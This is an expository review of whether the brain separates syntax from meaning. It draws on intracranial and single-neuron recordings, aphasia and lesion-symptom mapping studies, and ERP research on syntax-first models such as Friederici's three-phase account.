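Elliot Murphy's group in Houston uses surface electrodes, whose contacts are three millimetres wide, and depth electrodes, which enter the tissue and have contacts two millimetres long. Each contact records the combined activity of thousands of neurons. Researchers usually analyse the fast part of the signal, between 70 and 150 cycles per second, because it closely follows the firing of nearby cells. Microelectrodes are fine enough to pick up the pulses of individual neurons.

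### Encoding a feature and being selective for it

A neuron encodes a feature if its firing varies with that feature. It is selective for the feature if its firing doesn't also vary with others. For example, a neuron that fires faster before nouns than before verbs encodes part of speech. If it also fires faster before words for food than before words for tools, it encodes meaning too, and isn't selective for syntax. A theory of separate circuits requires selective cells or patches of cortex. Finding cells that encode syntax isn't enough to support it, because such cells should be common even if every cell in the language network encodes both syntax and meaning.

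Selectivity is much harder to demonstrate, because it depends on not finding other effects, and noisy recordings can hide effects that exist. Suppose that every site in a region responds to both structure and meaning, and that an experiment has an independent 30 per cent chance of detecting each response. It will detect both responses at about 9 per cent of the sites and only one at about 42 per cent, so about four fifths of the sites with any detected response will wrongly look selective.

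### Neighbouring patches in the temporal lobe

The best-known evidence for separate patches comes from *Minimal phrase composition revealed by intracranial recordings* (Murphy, Woolnough and colleagues, 2022). Nineteen patients heard pairs of words and judged whether each pair matched a picture. Some pairs were ordinary phrases, such as "red boat". Others had an invented word in first or second place, such as "bleeg boat" or "red fulg". The researchers compared real words with invented ones to find sites that responded to whether a word was real. They then compared phrases like "red boat" with the other two kinds of pair to find sites that responded when two words combined into a phrase.

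Sites close together along the lower bank of the posterior superior temporal sulcus responded to one of these differences but not the other. The phrase effect appeared between 210 and 300 milliseconds, and the word-status effect from about 300 to 700 milliseconds. In a preprint of the study, Murphy, Woolnough and colleagues (2021) counted 39 electrodes across the brain with a phrase effect, 97 with a word-status effect and only three with both. The inferior frontal gyrus showed no phrase effect in the fast signal. However, slower activity in its pars triangularis became more synchronised with the posterior temporal lobe during phrases in most of the patients who had electrodes in both places. This fits Matchin and Hickok's account better than accounts in which frontal cortex builds the structure.

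The experiment separates a response to unfamiliar words from a response to meaningful phrases, but this split does not correspond neatly to meaning and syntax. The word-status sites responded more strongly to invented words than to real ones. The researchers attribute this to the extra work of trying to make sense of an unfamiliar sound, which is different from storing or retrieving the meaning of "boat". The phrase sites responded to "red boat", which has both a grammatical structure and a combined meaning. In the preprint, the researchers make a direct claim only about combining meanings, though they "suspect" the same area also handles minimal syntax.

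The study's design may also have made overlap rarer. To count as a phrase site, a site had to respond more strongly to "red boat" than to the pairs with invented words. A site that responds strongly to invented words tends to fail that test, unless its two responses occur at different times.

### Phrases and agreement

In a follow-up, *Multiple dimensions of syntactic structure are resolved earliest in posterior temporal cortex* (2024), Murphy, Rollo and colleagues tried to isolate syntax more directly. Ten patients heard a verb after an invented word ("trab run"), after a pronoun that agreed with it ("they run"), or after a pronoun that didn't ("they runs"). The researchers compared responses to the first two to look for phrase building, and responses to the last two to look for agreement checking. Both effects appeared in the posterior temporal lobe about 300 milliseconds after the verb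 began, and in inferior frontal cortex at about 500 milliseconds.

Sites that responded only to agreement errors were scattered over the frontal, temporal and parietal lobes. Fewer sites responded to both phrases and agreement errors, and these were mostly in posterior temporal and inferior frontal cortex. The researchers suggest that the posterior temporal lobe builds the basic structure, and that frontal cortex then maintains it or uses it in interpretation.

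These results call for caution for three reasons. The patients heard "trab run" while listening for bursts of noise, but "they run" while judging whether phrases were correct, so the apparent phrase effect could partly reflect the change of task. "They run" also has a meaning that "trab run" lacks, so this comparison mixes structure with meaning, as the 2022 one did. Finally, each patient heard only 20 agreement errors, compared with 120 correct phrases.

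The timing of the agreement effect is also puzzling. In the posterior middle temporal gyrus, it was already significant in the window from 100 to 300 milliseconds. But the errors were always a missing or extra "s" at the end of the verb, and the verbs lasted 560 milliseconds on average, so in most trials a listener couldn't have known about the error that early. Murphy and colleagues suggest that the earliest response came from shorter verbs with a missing "s", as in "he run", but only a quarter of the errors, about five per patient, were of this kind.

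### Patches in the frontal lobe

In *Distinct spatiotemporal patterns of syntactic and semantic processing in human inferior frontal gyrus*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2022) compared grammatical errors with an error of meaning, which neither Houston experiment did. They recorded from ten Mandarin speakers who read short sentences word by word while awake during brain tumour surgery. The correct sentences were like "Girl wore bracelet and ring". One grammatical error put an adverb before a noun ("Girl wore very bracelet and ring"), and another put adjectives where nouns belonged ("Girl wore beautiful and stylish"). The error of meaning paired a verb with an object that didn't fit it ("Girl invited bracelet and ring").

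Fifty-eight electrodes over the inferior frontal gyrus responded more strongly to at least one type of error than to correct sentences, and 49 of them responded to only one type. The electrodes for grammar and for meaning were intermingled, with no sign of separate zones at a larger scale. The researchers used the proportion of electrodes that responded to two types of error to estimate that patches with a single function were no more than about 3.25 millimetres across. Patches that small would explain why functional MRI does not find them, especially after averaging over a whole region. But the estimate assumes that such patches exist and that an electrode responding to two types of error must straddle a boundary between them.

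Activity during the correct sentences alone predicted which type of error an electrode would respond to, with 46 to 73 per cent accuracy, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. This gives the study an advantage over most experiments with errors, because it shows that the electrodes also differed during ordinary reading.

The breakdown of the 58 electrodes is weaker evidence for a syntax circuit. Eight responded only to the error of meaning, and three responded to that error and a grammatical one. The other 47 responded only to grammatical errors, but just six of those responded to both kinds of grammatical error. If these electrodes lay over patches that process syntax in general, far more of them should have responded to both. Either the patches are specialised for particular grammatical problems, or the experiment missed many of the weaker responses, in which case it could also have missed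 responses to meaning. The timing doesn't divide neatly into syntax and meaning either. Responses began at 113 milliseconds for the misplaced adverb, 122 for the error of meaning and 283 for the misplaced adjective.

Recordings from people who are speaking also suggest divisions within frontal cortex. Morgan, Devinsky and colleagues, in *Decoding words during sentence production with ECoG reveals syntactic role encoding* (2025), trained a program to recognise the brain activity for each of six words as ten patients named pictures. They then used it to track the same words while the patients described scenes. In passive sentences, the inferior frontal gyrus represented the subject and the middle frontal gyrus represented the object. This division could reflect grammatical roles, but it could equally reflect who did what to whom, because the subject of a passive sentence is also the person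 or thing acted on.

### Single neurons in conversation

*Semantic encoding during language comprehension at single-cell resolution* describes neurons in the left prefrontal cortex that responded selectively to word meanings as patients listened to speech. In *Mapping the neuronal building blocks of human language with language models*, Cai, Kfir and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence on grammar, from recordings of individual neurons as people talked.

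Eight patients with severe epilepsy had arrays of microelectrodes in their frontal and temporal lobes during monitoring before surgery. *Neuroscience breakthrough uses AI to uncover the cellular building blocks* (Dolan, 2026), a news article that includes comments from Cai, describes the recordings. Over 14 sessions, the researchers followed 579 neurons while the patients answered questions about their feelings, health, opinions and other subjects. The patients produced 10,460 words in 1,895 different sentences. Because they weren't given phrases to repeat, the material is far richer than the two-word phrases from Houston.

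The researchers used language models to label the transcripts. Parsing programs marked each word's part of speech, its grammatical relation to other words and its depth in the sentence, which is the number of nested phrases that contain it. The researchers then tested whether a neuron's firing just before a word varied with these labels. About 9 per cent of the neurons responded preferentially to a part of speech. The firing of about 16 per cent varied with depth, and that of about 10 per cent varied with grammatical relations, such as whether the coming word would be a subject or a direct object. Other neurons tracked transitions between phrases.

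To study context, the researchers also used a large language model's context-dependent representations of the words to predict the neurons' firing. The neurons' activity reflected up to five preceding words, and prediction was best about a second before the patient said the word. When the researchers gave the model swapped sentences or meaningless substitute words, its representations no longer predicted the firing. This control shows that the firing depended on the content of the conversation, but not whether it depended on grammar or meaning, because a language model's representation of a word contains both.

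The evidence for selectivity is a separate result. According to Dolan, only about 2 per cent of the recorded neurons encoded both syntactic and semantic information. Whether this is fewer than chance would produce depends on how many neurons encoded meaning. Between 16 and 35 per cent of the neurons must have encoded at least one of the three grammatical properties above, depending on how much the groups overlap. Suppose neurons encoded meaning independently of whether they encoded grammar. If 10 per cent encoded meaning, between 1.6 and 3.5 per cent would encode both by chance, so the observed 2 per cent would be unremarkable. If 30 per cent encoded meaning, about 5 to 10 per cent would encode both by chance, so the observed 2 per cent would mean that neurons do tend to specialise.

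Natural conversation also makes it harder to tell grammar from meaning. Nouns mostly name things and verbs mostly name events, so a neuron that appears to respond to part of speech may instead be responding to a broad difference in meaning. Subjects tend to be people who do something, and deeply embedded words tend to come late in a sentence. An experiment with prepared sentences can separate some of these properties, but the speech is less natural.

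The researchers compared each neuron with the slower electrical signal from the surrounding tissue, which reflects thousands of cells. Where that signal varied with part of speech, the neuron at the same spot often tracked something quite different. This affects the studies of patches, because a patch that looks selective may contain cells with other functions, and selective cells may together make up a patch that responds to everything. The neurons that tracked language were spread widely over frontal and temporal cortex, with stronger responses in the left hemisphere. Sares points out in *Using Large Language Models to Map Grammar in the Brain* that averages over a region would hardly reveal such an arrangement.

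### How far this changes the case against a syntax circuit

In May 2025, Fedorenko said that populations of neurons, single cells or oscillations across the network might be selective for syntax, "but at present, no such evidence exists". Her earlier work with electrodes had pointed towards integration of syntax and meaning. In Fedorenko (2016), activity increased over the course of a sentence, and the full effect appeared only for real sentences, which have both structure and meaning.

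Her statement was too strong even then. Zhu and colleagues and Murphy's group had already published their results, and *A low-activity cortical network selectively encodes syntax* (2024) had described three networks for syntax, concentrated in the middle and inferior frontal gyri, in people producing sentences. She could fairly have called the evidence weak, since the comprehension experiments had either not separated structure from meaning or found sites that responded to one grammatical error but not to another.

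The 2026 results make the statement out of date. Single human neurons encode grammatical properties, and few of those neurons detectably encode meaning as well. This is some evidence for selectivity at the scale of cells, where Fedorenko had thought it possible, but it doesn't show that any neuron carries only syntactic information. To show that, researchers would have to vary structure and meaning independently while recording from the same cell, and find that any effect of meaning was negligible.

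The neuron recordings also do not contradict the imaging results, most of which come from reading and listening. A speaker starts with a meaning and has to find words and an order for them, while a listener starts with the words and has to work out the meaning. Matchin and Hickok expect frontal cortex to contribute to grammar mainly in speaking, so frontal neurons whose activity tracks grammar during conversation would fit their account even if the same neurons did little during comprehension. Cai told Dolan that the team still needs to study comprehension and record from more regions. Epilepsy might also have altered the patients' brains, although the researchers chose areas where language was intact. The sample of 579 neurons from eight people is too small to show how such cells are distributed in the general population.

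Studying single cells may not show whether the brain separates syntax from meaning. *Unifying the structures of language in a neural population code* (2026) argues that the brain, like a large language model, represents many kinds of linguistic structure in one code distributed over many neurons. Such a code can include some selective cells, but it can also keep syntax and meaning apart without them, just as the sum and difference of two units' activity can carry separate information. To test for this separation, researchers have to check whether they can read structure from the joint activity of many neurons regardless of what the words mean.

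## What brain damage shows about separate syntax and meaning

A neuron or a patch of cortex can respond to grammar without being necessary for it. To learn what a person needs to understand a sentence, researchers study people with aphasia. For decades, the best-known argument for a syntax area came from one form, Broca's aphasia. People with Broca's aphasia speak slowly and with effort and leave out many articles and word endings, but they seem to understand most of what they hear in conversation. Until the 1970s, according to *Grammatical Parallelism in Aphasia*, researchers assumed that these patients understood syntax normally.

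### Sentences that word meanings cannot settle

Caramazza and Zurif (1976), in *Dissociation of Algorithmic and Heuristic Processes in Language Comprehension*, showed that this impression was misleading. They read sentences to five people with Broca's aphasia, who chose which of two pictures matched. In some sentences, such as "The apple that the boy is eating is red", the meanings of the words are enough to work out who is eating what, because apples don't eat boys. Others were reversible, such as "The cat that the dog is biting is black", in which either animal could be biting the other. A third kind described improbable events, such as a baby scaring a lion.

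In the most important trials, the wrong picture showed the same characters with their roles swapped. The patients chose correctly about 90 per cent of the time for sentences like the one about the apple, but did no better than guessing for the reversible and improbable ones, getting about half right. They did much better when the wrong picture showed a different action or colour, so they evidently knew the words. Caramazza and Zurif concluded that the patients could no longer work out sentence structure and were relying on word meanings, plausibility and the usual order of words. The patients' speech also lacked grammar, so a single loss of syntax seemed to explain both problems. Since Broca's aphasia commonly follows damage to the left frontal lobe, Caramazza and Zurif inferred that the frontal language area is necessary for syntax.

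The evidence for that inference was thin. Each patient heard only two sentences of each kind with a swapped-role picture, so each key percentage comes from ten answers by five people. Five people with conduction aphasia, whose main difficulty is repeating what they hear, also failed in the same way. Yet they speak with varied grammar, and their damage lies further back in the brain. Caramazza and Zurif suggested that this damage had cut a connection to Broca's area, but syntax might equally depend on the damaged tissue itself.

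The study also found no patients with the opposite pattern, good syntax with poor word meaning. People with Wernicke's aphasia might have shown it, because they speak fluently but with little content and usually understand poorly. The five in this study scored fairly well overall with no clear pattern, probably because only people with mild cases could follow the instructions. The study therefore showed only half of a double dissociation, and the greater difficulty of reversible sentences might explain that half.

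Caramazza and Zurif's patients had also kept only a limited kind of meaning. *The Language Network Is Recruited but Not Required for Nonverbal Event Semantics* describes two people with profound aphasia who could still judge whether pictured events were plausible. They matched sentences to pictures with only 61 and 46 per cent accuracy, where guessing would give 50 and healthy people scored 98. People can therefore know who usually does what to whom while understanding hardly any sentences, and they could use that knowledge and a few word meanings to interpret the sentence about the apple. The reversible sentences require combinatorial semantics, the ability to combine word meanings into the meaning of a sentence. Caramazza and Zurif's patients failed on these sentences because they couldn't tell who was biting whom, so their syntax and combinatorial semantics broke down together.

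### Similar problems after damage elsewhere

Broca's aphasia is defined by its symptoms, which are a poor guide to where the damage is. Wilson and Saygın (2004), in *Grammaticality Judgment in Aphasia*, studied 22 people with various types of aphasia. Of the twelve whose damage included Broca's area, only five had Broca's aphasia, and one of the six people with Broca's aphasia had no damage to that area.

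In 1983, Linebarger, Schwartz and Saffran found that four patients who failed comprehension tests that depend on syntax could still judge well whether sentences were grammatical, with an average score of 82 per cent. They suggested that the patients could build the structure of a sentence but couldn't use it to work out the meaning. Wilson and Saygın tested grammatical judgement with subtler errors, and their patients did worse. Those with Broca's aphasia averaged 65 per cent and those with Wernicke's aphasia 58. People with anomic aphasia, whose main problem is finding words, averaged 77, and healthy people of the same age averaged 89. So poor grammatical judgement was not limited to Broca's aphasia.

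It also didn't depend on damage to Broca's area, since patients with and without such damage both averaged 66 per cent. But patients with posterior temporal damage averaged 60 per cent, while those without it averaged 74. The study shows that syntax can suffer after damage in many places, but it also suggests that posterior temporal damage is worse. It therefore only partly supports Fedorenko, who cites it as evidence that damage to any part of the language network causes similar problems with syntax.

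Dick, Bates and colleagues (2001), in *Language Deficits, Localization, and Grammar*, argued that a selective problem with syntax needn't involve a syntax area. They tested sentences with unusual word orders, such as "It was the boy who the girl hit". People with several types of aphasia had particular trouble with these, and so did healthy students who heard them under difficult conditions, such as distorted sound. Complex syntax may be the first thing to fail when any part of the language system is under strain.

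Dick and colleagues also argued that no patient has lost grammar alone, because everyone with aphasia has some trouble finding words. This argument is weaker, since failing to find a word is different from not knowing what it means, and they note that patients often keep detailed knowledge of word meanings.

A later study of 66 patients with left-hemisphere damage tested the role of Broca's area more directly. Eleven had damage that included Broca's area but spared the temporal lobe. These eleven averaged above 80 per cent when matching pictures to sentences with unusual word orders, far better than the guessing that Caramazza and Zurif had observed. Among the patients who had particular trouble with such sentences, the damage overlapped most in the posterior superior temporal and inferior parietal areas. Frontal damage was instead associated with a bias towards one of the two answers when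 patients judged whether sentences were plausible, which suggests that Broca's area helps people deal with the demands of the test.

### Lesion-symptom mapping

The analysis of those 66 patients used lesion-symptom mapping, which starts with the location of the damage, whereas the older studies started with a type of aphasia. Researchers trace each patient's damage on a brain scan. Then, for each small block of tissue, they compare the test scores of patients with damage there to the scores of patients without it. They usually also adjust for the total size of the damage, because a large stroke destroys more areas and impairs more abilities, which can make an irrelevant area look important.

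Matchin, Basilakos and colleagues (2022), in *Functional differentiation in the language network revealed by lesion-symptom mapping*, applied the method to three overlapping groups of 92, 121 and 218 stroke patients. They measured syntactic comprehension by each patient's score on reversible sentences with unusual word orders, adjusted for the score on simple reversible sentences with the same nouns and verbs. A patient whose only problem was mishearing or not knowing the words should do badly on both. The researchers also compared brain areas directly, which earlier lesion studies had not done, and required a p-value below 0.01 because they made five such comparisons.

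| Difficulty | Areas where damage predicted it | Direct comparison with another area |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding complex sentences | Posterior middle temporal gyrus; anterior superior temporal sulcus | Posterior temporal stronger than inferior frontal (p = 0.003) |
| Agrammatic speech, with simplified sentences and missing grammatical words | Posterior inferior frontal gyrus | Not significantly stronger than posterior temporal (p = 0.075) or anterior temporal (p = 0.356) |
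| Pointing to a named object | Angular gyrus; posterior middle temporal gyrus; anterior superior temporal sulcus | Angular gyrus stronger than inferior frontal (p < 0.001) |
| Naming as many animals as possible in a minute | Angular gyrus | Angular gyrus versus inferior frontal missed the threshold (p = 0.024) |

The two significant comparisons are good evidence against the idea that all language areas contribute equally to everything, but they fall short of a double dissociation between syntax and word meaning. Posterior temporal damage predicted trouble with both single words and complex sentences, which agrees with the imaging result that this area responds to both. Angular gyrus damage predicted trouble with words but not with complex sentences, which is closer to the word-meaning half of a double dissociation. But Matchin and colleagues compared the angular gyrus directly only with frontal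 cortex, not with the posterior temporal area. The imaging results also suggest that the angular gyrus deals more with general knowledge of events than with the meanings of words. The researchers say that their results don't show that any of these areas is reserved for syntax or for word meaning.

The link between posterior temporal damage and trouble with syntax doesn't depend on using complicated sentences, which also require more memory. Fahey, Fridriksson and colleagues (2024), in *Lesion-symptom Mapping of Acceptability Judgments in Chronic Poststroke Aphasia*, asked 25 patients and 16 healthy people to detect errors in word order, agreement, and the kinds of phrase a verb allows. The patients' ability to detect these errors was related to posterior temporal damage but not to inferior frontal damage.

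Some researchers doubt that comprehension is possible without the frontal area. In *Left inferior frontal cortex and syntax*, Tyler, Marslen-Wilson and colleagues (2011) scanned 14 patients as they listened to sentences with ambiguous phrases such as "bullying teenagers", which can refer to teenagers who bully or to the act of bullying them. Patients with more intact tissue and more activity in area 45 and the posterior middle temporal gyrus did better on tests of syntax. Tyler and colleagues concluded that syntax depends on the two areas working together, and that damage to either, or to their connection, disrupts it. They allow that the frontal area may not be specialised for syntax. It may be important for choosing between the two readings of an ambiguous phrase. With only 14 patients, the study is weaker evidence on location than the larger ones, but it illustrates that a lesion can impair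 a function by disconnecting an area it doesn't damage.

### Two ways of getting grammar wrong in speech

Speech seems to show a cleaner double dissociation. In agrammatism, speakers simplify their sentences and leave out grammatical words and endings, as in "Cinderella one shoe". In paragrammatism, they produce plenty of grammar but misuse it, as in "she came the house" or "the queen and king is there". Some researchers have argued that both come from the same problem, and that people who struggle to speak just produce less of everything.

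Matchin, Basilakos and colleagues (2020), in *Agrammatism and Paragrammatism*, tested this with recordings of stroke patients retelling the story of Cinderella. Of the 53 speakers, four experts classified 11 as agrammatic, 21 as paragrammatic and four as both. Agrammatism was associated with damage to Broca's area (p = 0.001) but not to the posterior temporal lobe (p = 0.873). Paragrammatism was associated with posterior temporal damage (p < 0.001) but not with damage to Broca's area (p = 0.930). Matchin and Hickok's account predicts this pattern because it places hierarchical structure in the temporal lobe and its conversion into a sequence in the frontal lobe.

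The main weakness is that the diagnosis of paragrammatism was unreliable. When the experts separately rated ten recordings again, their agreement was 0.90 for agrammatism but only 0.25 for paragrammatism, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Also, none of the four p-values comes from a direct comparison of the two areas. The 2022 study compared them directly for agrammatism in 92 patients, including these 53, and the frontal area's advantage was not significant.

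In *Distinct Patterns of Syntactic Errors Doubly Dissociate in Chronic Poststroke Aphasia*, Yeaton, Fahey and colleagues (2026) classified every utterance instead of relying on an overall impression of each speaker. They counted an error as hierarchical if the relations between words were wrong, for example if a verb had the wrong kind of phrase after it. They counted it as a linearization error if the speaker put words in the wrong order, used the wrong ending or spoke in telegraphic fragments. In 79 patients, hierarchical errors were associated with temporal and parietal damage, and linearization errors with damage to the middle and inferior frontal gyri. A statistical model with a separate pattern of damage for each type of error predicted patients' errors far better than a model with one shared pattern.

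This is stronger evidence for two kinds of grammatical failure, but it isn't an independent replication because 51 of the patients had also been in the 2020 study. The inferior frontal damage was in the pars orbitalis, not the pars triangularis, where Matchin and Hickok place the conversion into a sequence. The raters again had trouble recognising the temporal type, since they disagreed most over whether an utterance was grammatical or contained a hierarchical error.

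A double dissociation between two kinds of grammatical error suggests that syntax depends on more than one area, but it doesn't show whether syntax is separate from meaning. Yeaton and colleagues have some evidence on this because they also counted semantic errors. These went with damage to much of the superior temporal sulcus and middle temporal gyrus, roughly the region where damage produced hierarchical errors. Separate patterns of damage again predicted the two kinds of error better than a shared pattern did. However, the same test separated every pair of distinct error types, even pairs that included omitting a single grammatical word or ending, an error for which the researchers had found no sizeable site of damage. The test may therefore detect differences too small to amount to separate areas.

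### Whether damage to speech areas explains the results

Fedorenko objects that studies of aphasia don't distinguish damage to the language network from damage to nearby areas. The frontal language areas lie close to areas that plan speech movements, and the temporal ones lie close to areas that analyse speech sounds. A frontal stroke might therefore make speaking so laborious that patients simplify their grammar, and a temporal stroke might make sentences hard to hear.

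The double dissociation that Matchin and colleagues found in 2020 remained when they adjusted for how many words a minute each patient produced. Among patients without agrammatism, slow speech went with damage to the precentral gyrus, a strip behind Broca's area that controls movement, and this site hardly overlapped with the one for agrammatism. Yeaton and colleagues still found separate sites after adjusting for fluency, speech-sound errors and the ability to name objects. But 12 of the 15 agrammatic speakers in the 2020 study also had apraxia of speech, a difficulty planning speech movements, compared with 8 of the 25 paragrammatic speakers. Because agrammatism and apraxia were so closely linked, a statistical adjustment can't completely separate them.

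The reply is less convincing for comprehension, because adjusting for scores on simple sentences removes the effect of poor hearing only if poor hearing affects simple and complex sentences equally. Dick and colleagues found that distorted sound made unusual word orders especially hard for healthy students, which suggests that the effects are not equal. Some of the link between posterior temporal damage and difficulty with complex sentences could therefore come from impaired speech perception.

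Recovery also complicates the evidence, because most of these studies tested people long after their strokes. Fedorenko notes that language problems last longer after damage to the posterior temporal language area. A study of long-term patients might therefore link that area to almost any language ability simply because patients with damage elsewhere had recovered. Matchin and colleagues reply that recovery should only hide differences between areas. That holds if patients recover equally well from damage anywhere, but uneven recovery could create a difference. Uneven recovery can't explain all the findings, though, since agrammatic speech persists after frontal damage.

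### Losing word meanings and keeping grammar

Semantic dementia is the strongest candidate for the opposite pattern to that of Caramazza and Zurif's patients. It is a progressive disease in which the anterior temporal lobe wastes away, usually most severely on the left. Patients gradually lose the meanings of words and their knowledge of the things they stand for. Specific knowledge suffers most. Patients have trouble listing breeds of dog or kinds of boat but can still sort pictures into living and man-made things, according to Matchin and colleagues' summary of work by Hodges and others from 1992 onwards. Studies of people with anterior temporal damage or degeneration have found no sign of agrammatic speech.

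Some of the stroke patients whom Tyler and colleagues tested had poor syntax but apparently good word meaning. On a test of matching sentences to pictures, the worst-affected patient confused the roles in 16 of 34 sentences but made only two errors about the words. Thirteen patients also sorted 20 spoken nouns into living and non-living things, and none made a mistake. If semantic dementia spares syntax while these patients' strokes spared word meaning, a difference in difficulty can't explain both patterns, and the two abilities must depend at least partly on different brain tissue.

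This is the best evidence from brain damage for separating syntax from meaning, but the two groups didn't take the same tests. Researchers usually judge grammar in semantic dementia from speech, whereas Tyler's patients failed at comprehension. People with semantic dementia can still do a task with pictures that is similar to sorting things into living and non-living, so passing that sorting test doesn't prove that a patient's word meanings are intact. A proper double dissociation would need both groups to take equally demanding tests of word meaning and syntactic comprehension.

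The anterior temporal lobe may also play a role in syntax. In the 2022 study, damage there predicted some trouble with complex sentences, though less strongly than posterior temporal damage did. However, in the group of 66 patients, the 18 with anterior temporal damage had no special difficulty with unusual word orders on average. Semantic dementia can also affect both hemispheres and destroys knowledge that people use without language, so it separates grammar from a much broader store of knowledge than word meanings.

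Combinatorial semantics remains the hardest part of meaning to separate from syntax. A patient who can't tell who did what to whom may have failed to build the sentence's structure, or may have built it and failed to interpret it, as Linebarger and her colleagues suspected in 1983. *Distinct neural correlates of morphosyntactic and thematic comprehension processes in aphasia* criticises recent lesion studies for testing whether patients understand who did what to whom without also testing how they process grammatical endings. Matchin and colleagues predict that if researchers can separate the two problems, they will find that anterior temporal damage mainly impairs combining meanings, while posterior temporal damage mainly impairs combining words into a structure.

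## Whether the brain handles syntax before meaning

Brain damage can show which tissue people need to understand a sentence, but not the order in which an intact brain processes syntax and meaning. Some patients seem to build the structure of a sentence and then fail to interpret it, which might suggest that healthy people also build the structure first. Most of the evidence on the order in healthy people comes from event-related potentials.

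Models of comprehension are of two types. In a serial or "syntax-first" model, the listener builds an initial structure using only word categories, such as noun and verb, and considers the words' meanings afterwards. In an interactive model, the listener uses every kind of information as soon as it arrives, so plausibility can influence the structure from the start.

The claim that syntax comes first may mean only that the brain starts work on structure earlier than on meaning, or it may mean that the brain can't start on meaning until it has a structure to work with. Evidence of an earlier start doesn't establish the second claim, which is one of strict serial dependence. To test for dependence, researchers have to delay or disrupt the syntactic step and see whether the semantic step goes ahead anyway.

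### Friederici's three phases

Friederici's 2002 model is the syntax-first account that has most influenced ERP research. It divides the brain's response to each word into three phases, timed from the start of the word. Suppose a listener has reached the last word of the German sentence "Das Hemd wurde gebügelt" ("The shirt was ironed"). From 100 to 300 milliseconds, the brain identifies the word's category. The prefix "ge-" suggests a past participle, which fits after "wurde" ("was"), so the two can form a phrase. From 300 to 500 milliseconds, the brain retrieves the word's meaning, processes grammatical details such as agreement, and works out that the shirt is what was ironed. From 500 to 1,000 milliseconds, it integrates this information and repairs the analysis if the pieces conflict.

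Each phase has its own ERP sign, which researchers find by comparing responses to a word that causes trouble and one that doesn't. The ELAN (early left anterior negativity) is a negative wave over the left front of the head. The N400 is a negative wave that peaks at about 400 milliseconds, and the P600 is a positive wave at about 600.

| Time after word onset | What the brain does | Sign of trouble | Example |
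|---|---|---|---|
| 100–300 ms | Identifies the word's category and builds a local phrase | ELAN | "The blouse was on-the ironed" (German "am gebügelt") |
| 300–500 ms | Retrieves meaning, checks agreement and assigns roles | N400 for meaning; a later left anterior negativity (LAN) for agreement | "The thunderstorm was ironed" |
| 500–1,000 ms | Integrates the information and repairs the analysis | P600 | "The spoiled child throw the toy on the ground" |

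In this model, the brain processes each word in successive stages, but the stages for neighboring words can overlap. Osterhout, Kim and Kuperberg (2006), in *The Neurobiology of Sentence Comprehension*, estimate that people in normal conversation speak about three words a second. At that rate, the brain would still be integrating one word while it identified the category of the next.

The N400 and the P600 are far better established than the ELAN. Kutas and Hillyard discovered the N400 in 1980 with sentences such as "He spread his warm bread with socks". Hagoort (2003) points out in *How the brain solves the binding problem for language* that the N400 doesn't require an error. Readers show a larger N400 to "pocket" than to "mouth" after "Jenny put the sweet in her", although both make sense. Researchers discovered the P600 in the early 1990s. Grammatical errors can produce it even in sentences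 that make no sense. Readers showed a P600 to "smoke" in "The boiled watering-can smoke the telephone in the cat", compared with the equally absurd but grammatical "smokes".

These different waves suggest that the brain distinguishes structure from meaning, but they don't imply separate circuits. Kuperberg, Holcomb and colleagues (2003), in *Distinct patterns of neural modulation during the processing of conceptual and syntactic anomalies*, found the usual P600 to grammatical errors and N400 to implausible words. They also used functional MRI to scan the same people reading the same sentences. Activity in overlapping left temporal and inferior frontal areas increased for implausible words and decreased for grammatical errors.

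### Automatic and controlled responses to bad syntax

In the model, the brain processes syntax in two stages, one early and one late. Hahne and Friederici (1999), in *Electrophysiological Evidence for Two Steps in Syntactic Analysis*, tested whether these are different kinds of process by varying how common errors were. Phrase-structure errors appeared in 20 per cent of the sentences in one condition and 80 per cent in the other. An automatic process should be unaffected by the proportion, while a process under people's control might change once they learn to expect errors. The early response, the ELAN, was equally large in both conditions, but the late one, the P600, appeared only when errors were rare. They concluded that people build an initial structure automatically and have some control over whether they reanalyse it.

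Brain damage can also remove one response and leave the other. Friederici and Kotz (2003), in *The brain basis of syntactic processes*, report that patients with damage to the left inferior frontal gyrus or the left anterior temporal lobe show a P600 but no ELAN. Damage to the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep beneath the cortex, can abolish the P600, as Osterhout and colleagues note. It spares the ELAN, according to the evidence that Martin-Loeches, Sommer and colleagues (2026) review in *Gateway to Syntax*.

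This is good evidence that the ELAN and the P600 reflect different processes, but not that the process behind the P600 is syntactic. Misspelled words and wrong notes in familiar tunes can also produce waves like the P600. Osterhout and colleagues think the P600 may belong to a family of positive waves that follow any break in a pattern. That would explain why it disappeared when most sentences contained errors, since the errors were no longer surprising.

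### Words that are wrong in two ways

Friederici's model predicts that a word that doesn't fit the sentence's structure never reaches the phase in which the brain integrates its meaning. Researchers can test this using a word with both the wrong category and the wrong meaning. If the brain processes category and meaning in parallel, the word should produce an N400, whatever else it produces. If meaning has to wait for structure, the word should produce an ELAN but no N400.

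Friederici and Kotz describe an experiment in which German listeners heard sentences such as "The door lock was in-the eaten". This sentence violates syntax, because the preposition needs a noun after it, and meaning, because door locks aren't food. It produced an ELAN and a P600 but no N400, even though "The volcano was eaten", which violates only meaning, did produce an N400. Researchers call the missing N400 "semantic blocking".

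The result might only reflect the order in which listeners hear the information. In the German word "gegessen" ("eaten"), the prefix indicates the category before the rest of the word shows which verb it is. Friederici and Kotz therefore turned to words whose category becomes clear only at the end, such as "verpflanzt" ("replanted") and "Verpflanzung" ("replanting"). In "The book was despite replanted by a publisher", listeners hear a stem that doesn't suit books before they hear the ending that gives the wrong category. There was still no N400, but a left anterior negativity appeared between 400 and 800 milliseconds, starting about 100 milliseconds after the category became clear. They concluded that structure has priority even when information about meaning arrives earlier.

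Hagoort reports the opposite result from a Dutch experiment he ran with van den Brink. Listeners heard "The woman wiped the floor with an old messed made of twigs", where "broom" would have been correct. The Dutch word for "messed", "kliederde", lasts about 450 milliseconds, and the ending that marks it as a verb begins at about 300. The N400 started about 10 milliseconds before that ending, and an ELAN started about 100 milliseconds after it. The 10-millisecond gap is too short to be strong evidence, but the N400 clearly started before the ELAN, and the category error did not block it.

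Friederici and Kotz allow for an N400 if the stem is a word with a category of its own. In "invest-ment", for example, a listener may try to fit "invest" into the sentence before hearing the rest of the word. This doesn't explain the Dutch result very well. The stem was in a place where only a noun could go, so if listeners had already recognised it as a verb, the ELAN should have started before the ending arrived.

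More broadly, Hagoort thinks people use each piece of information immediately. On this view, an early response to "ge-" shows only that German speakers hear "ge-" early. He thinks the evidence favours some autonomy for syntax when the grammar allows only one structure, but he objects to a fixed first phase that excludes meaning.

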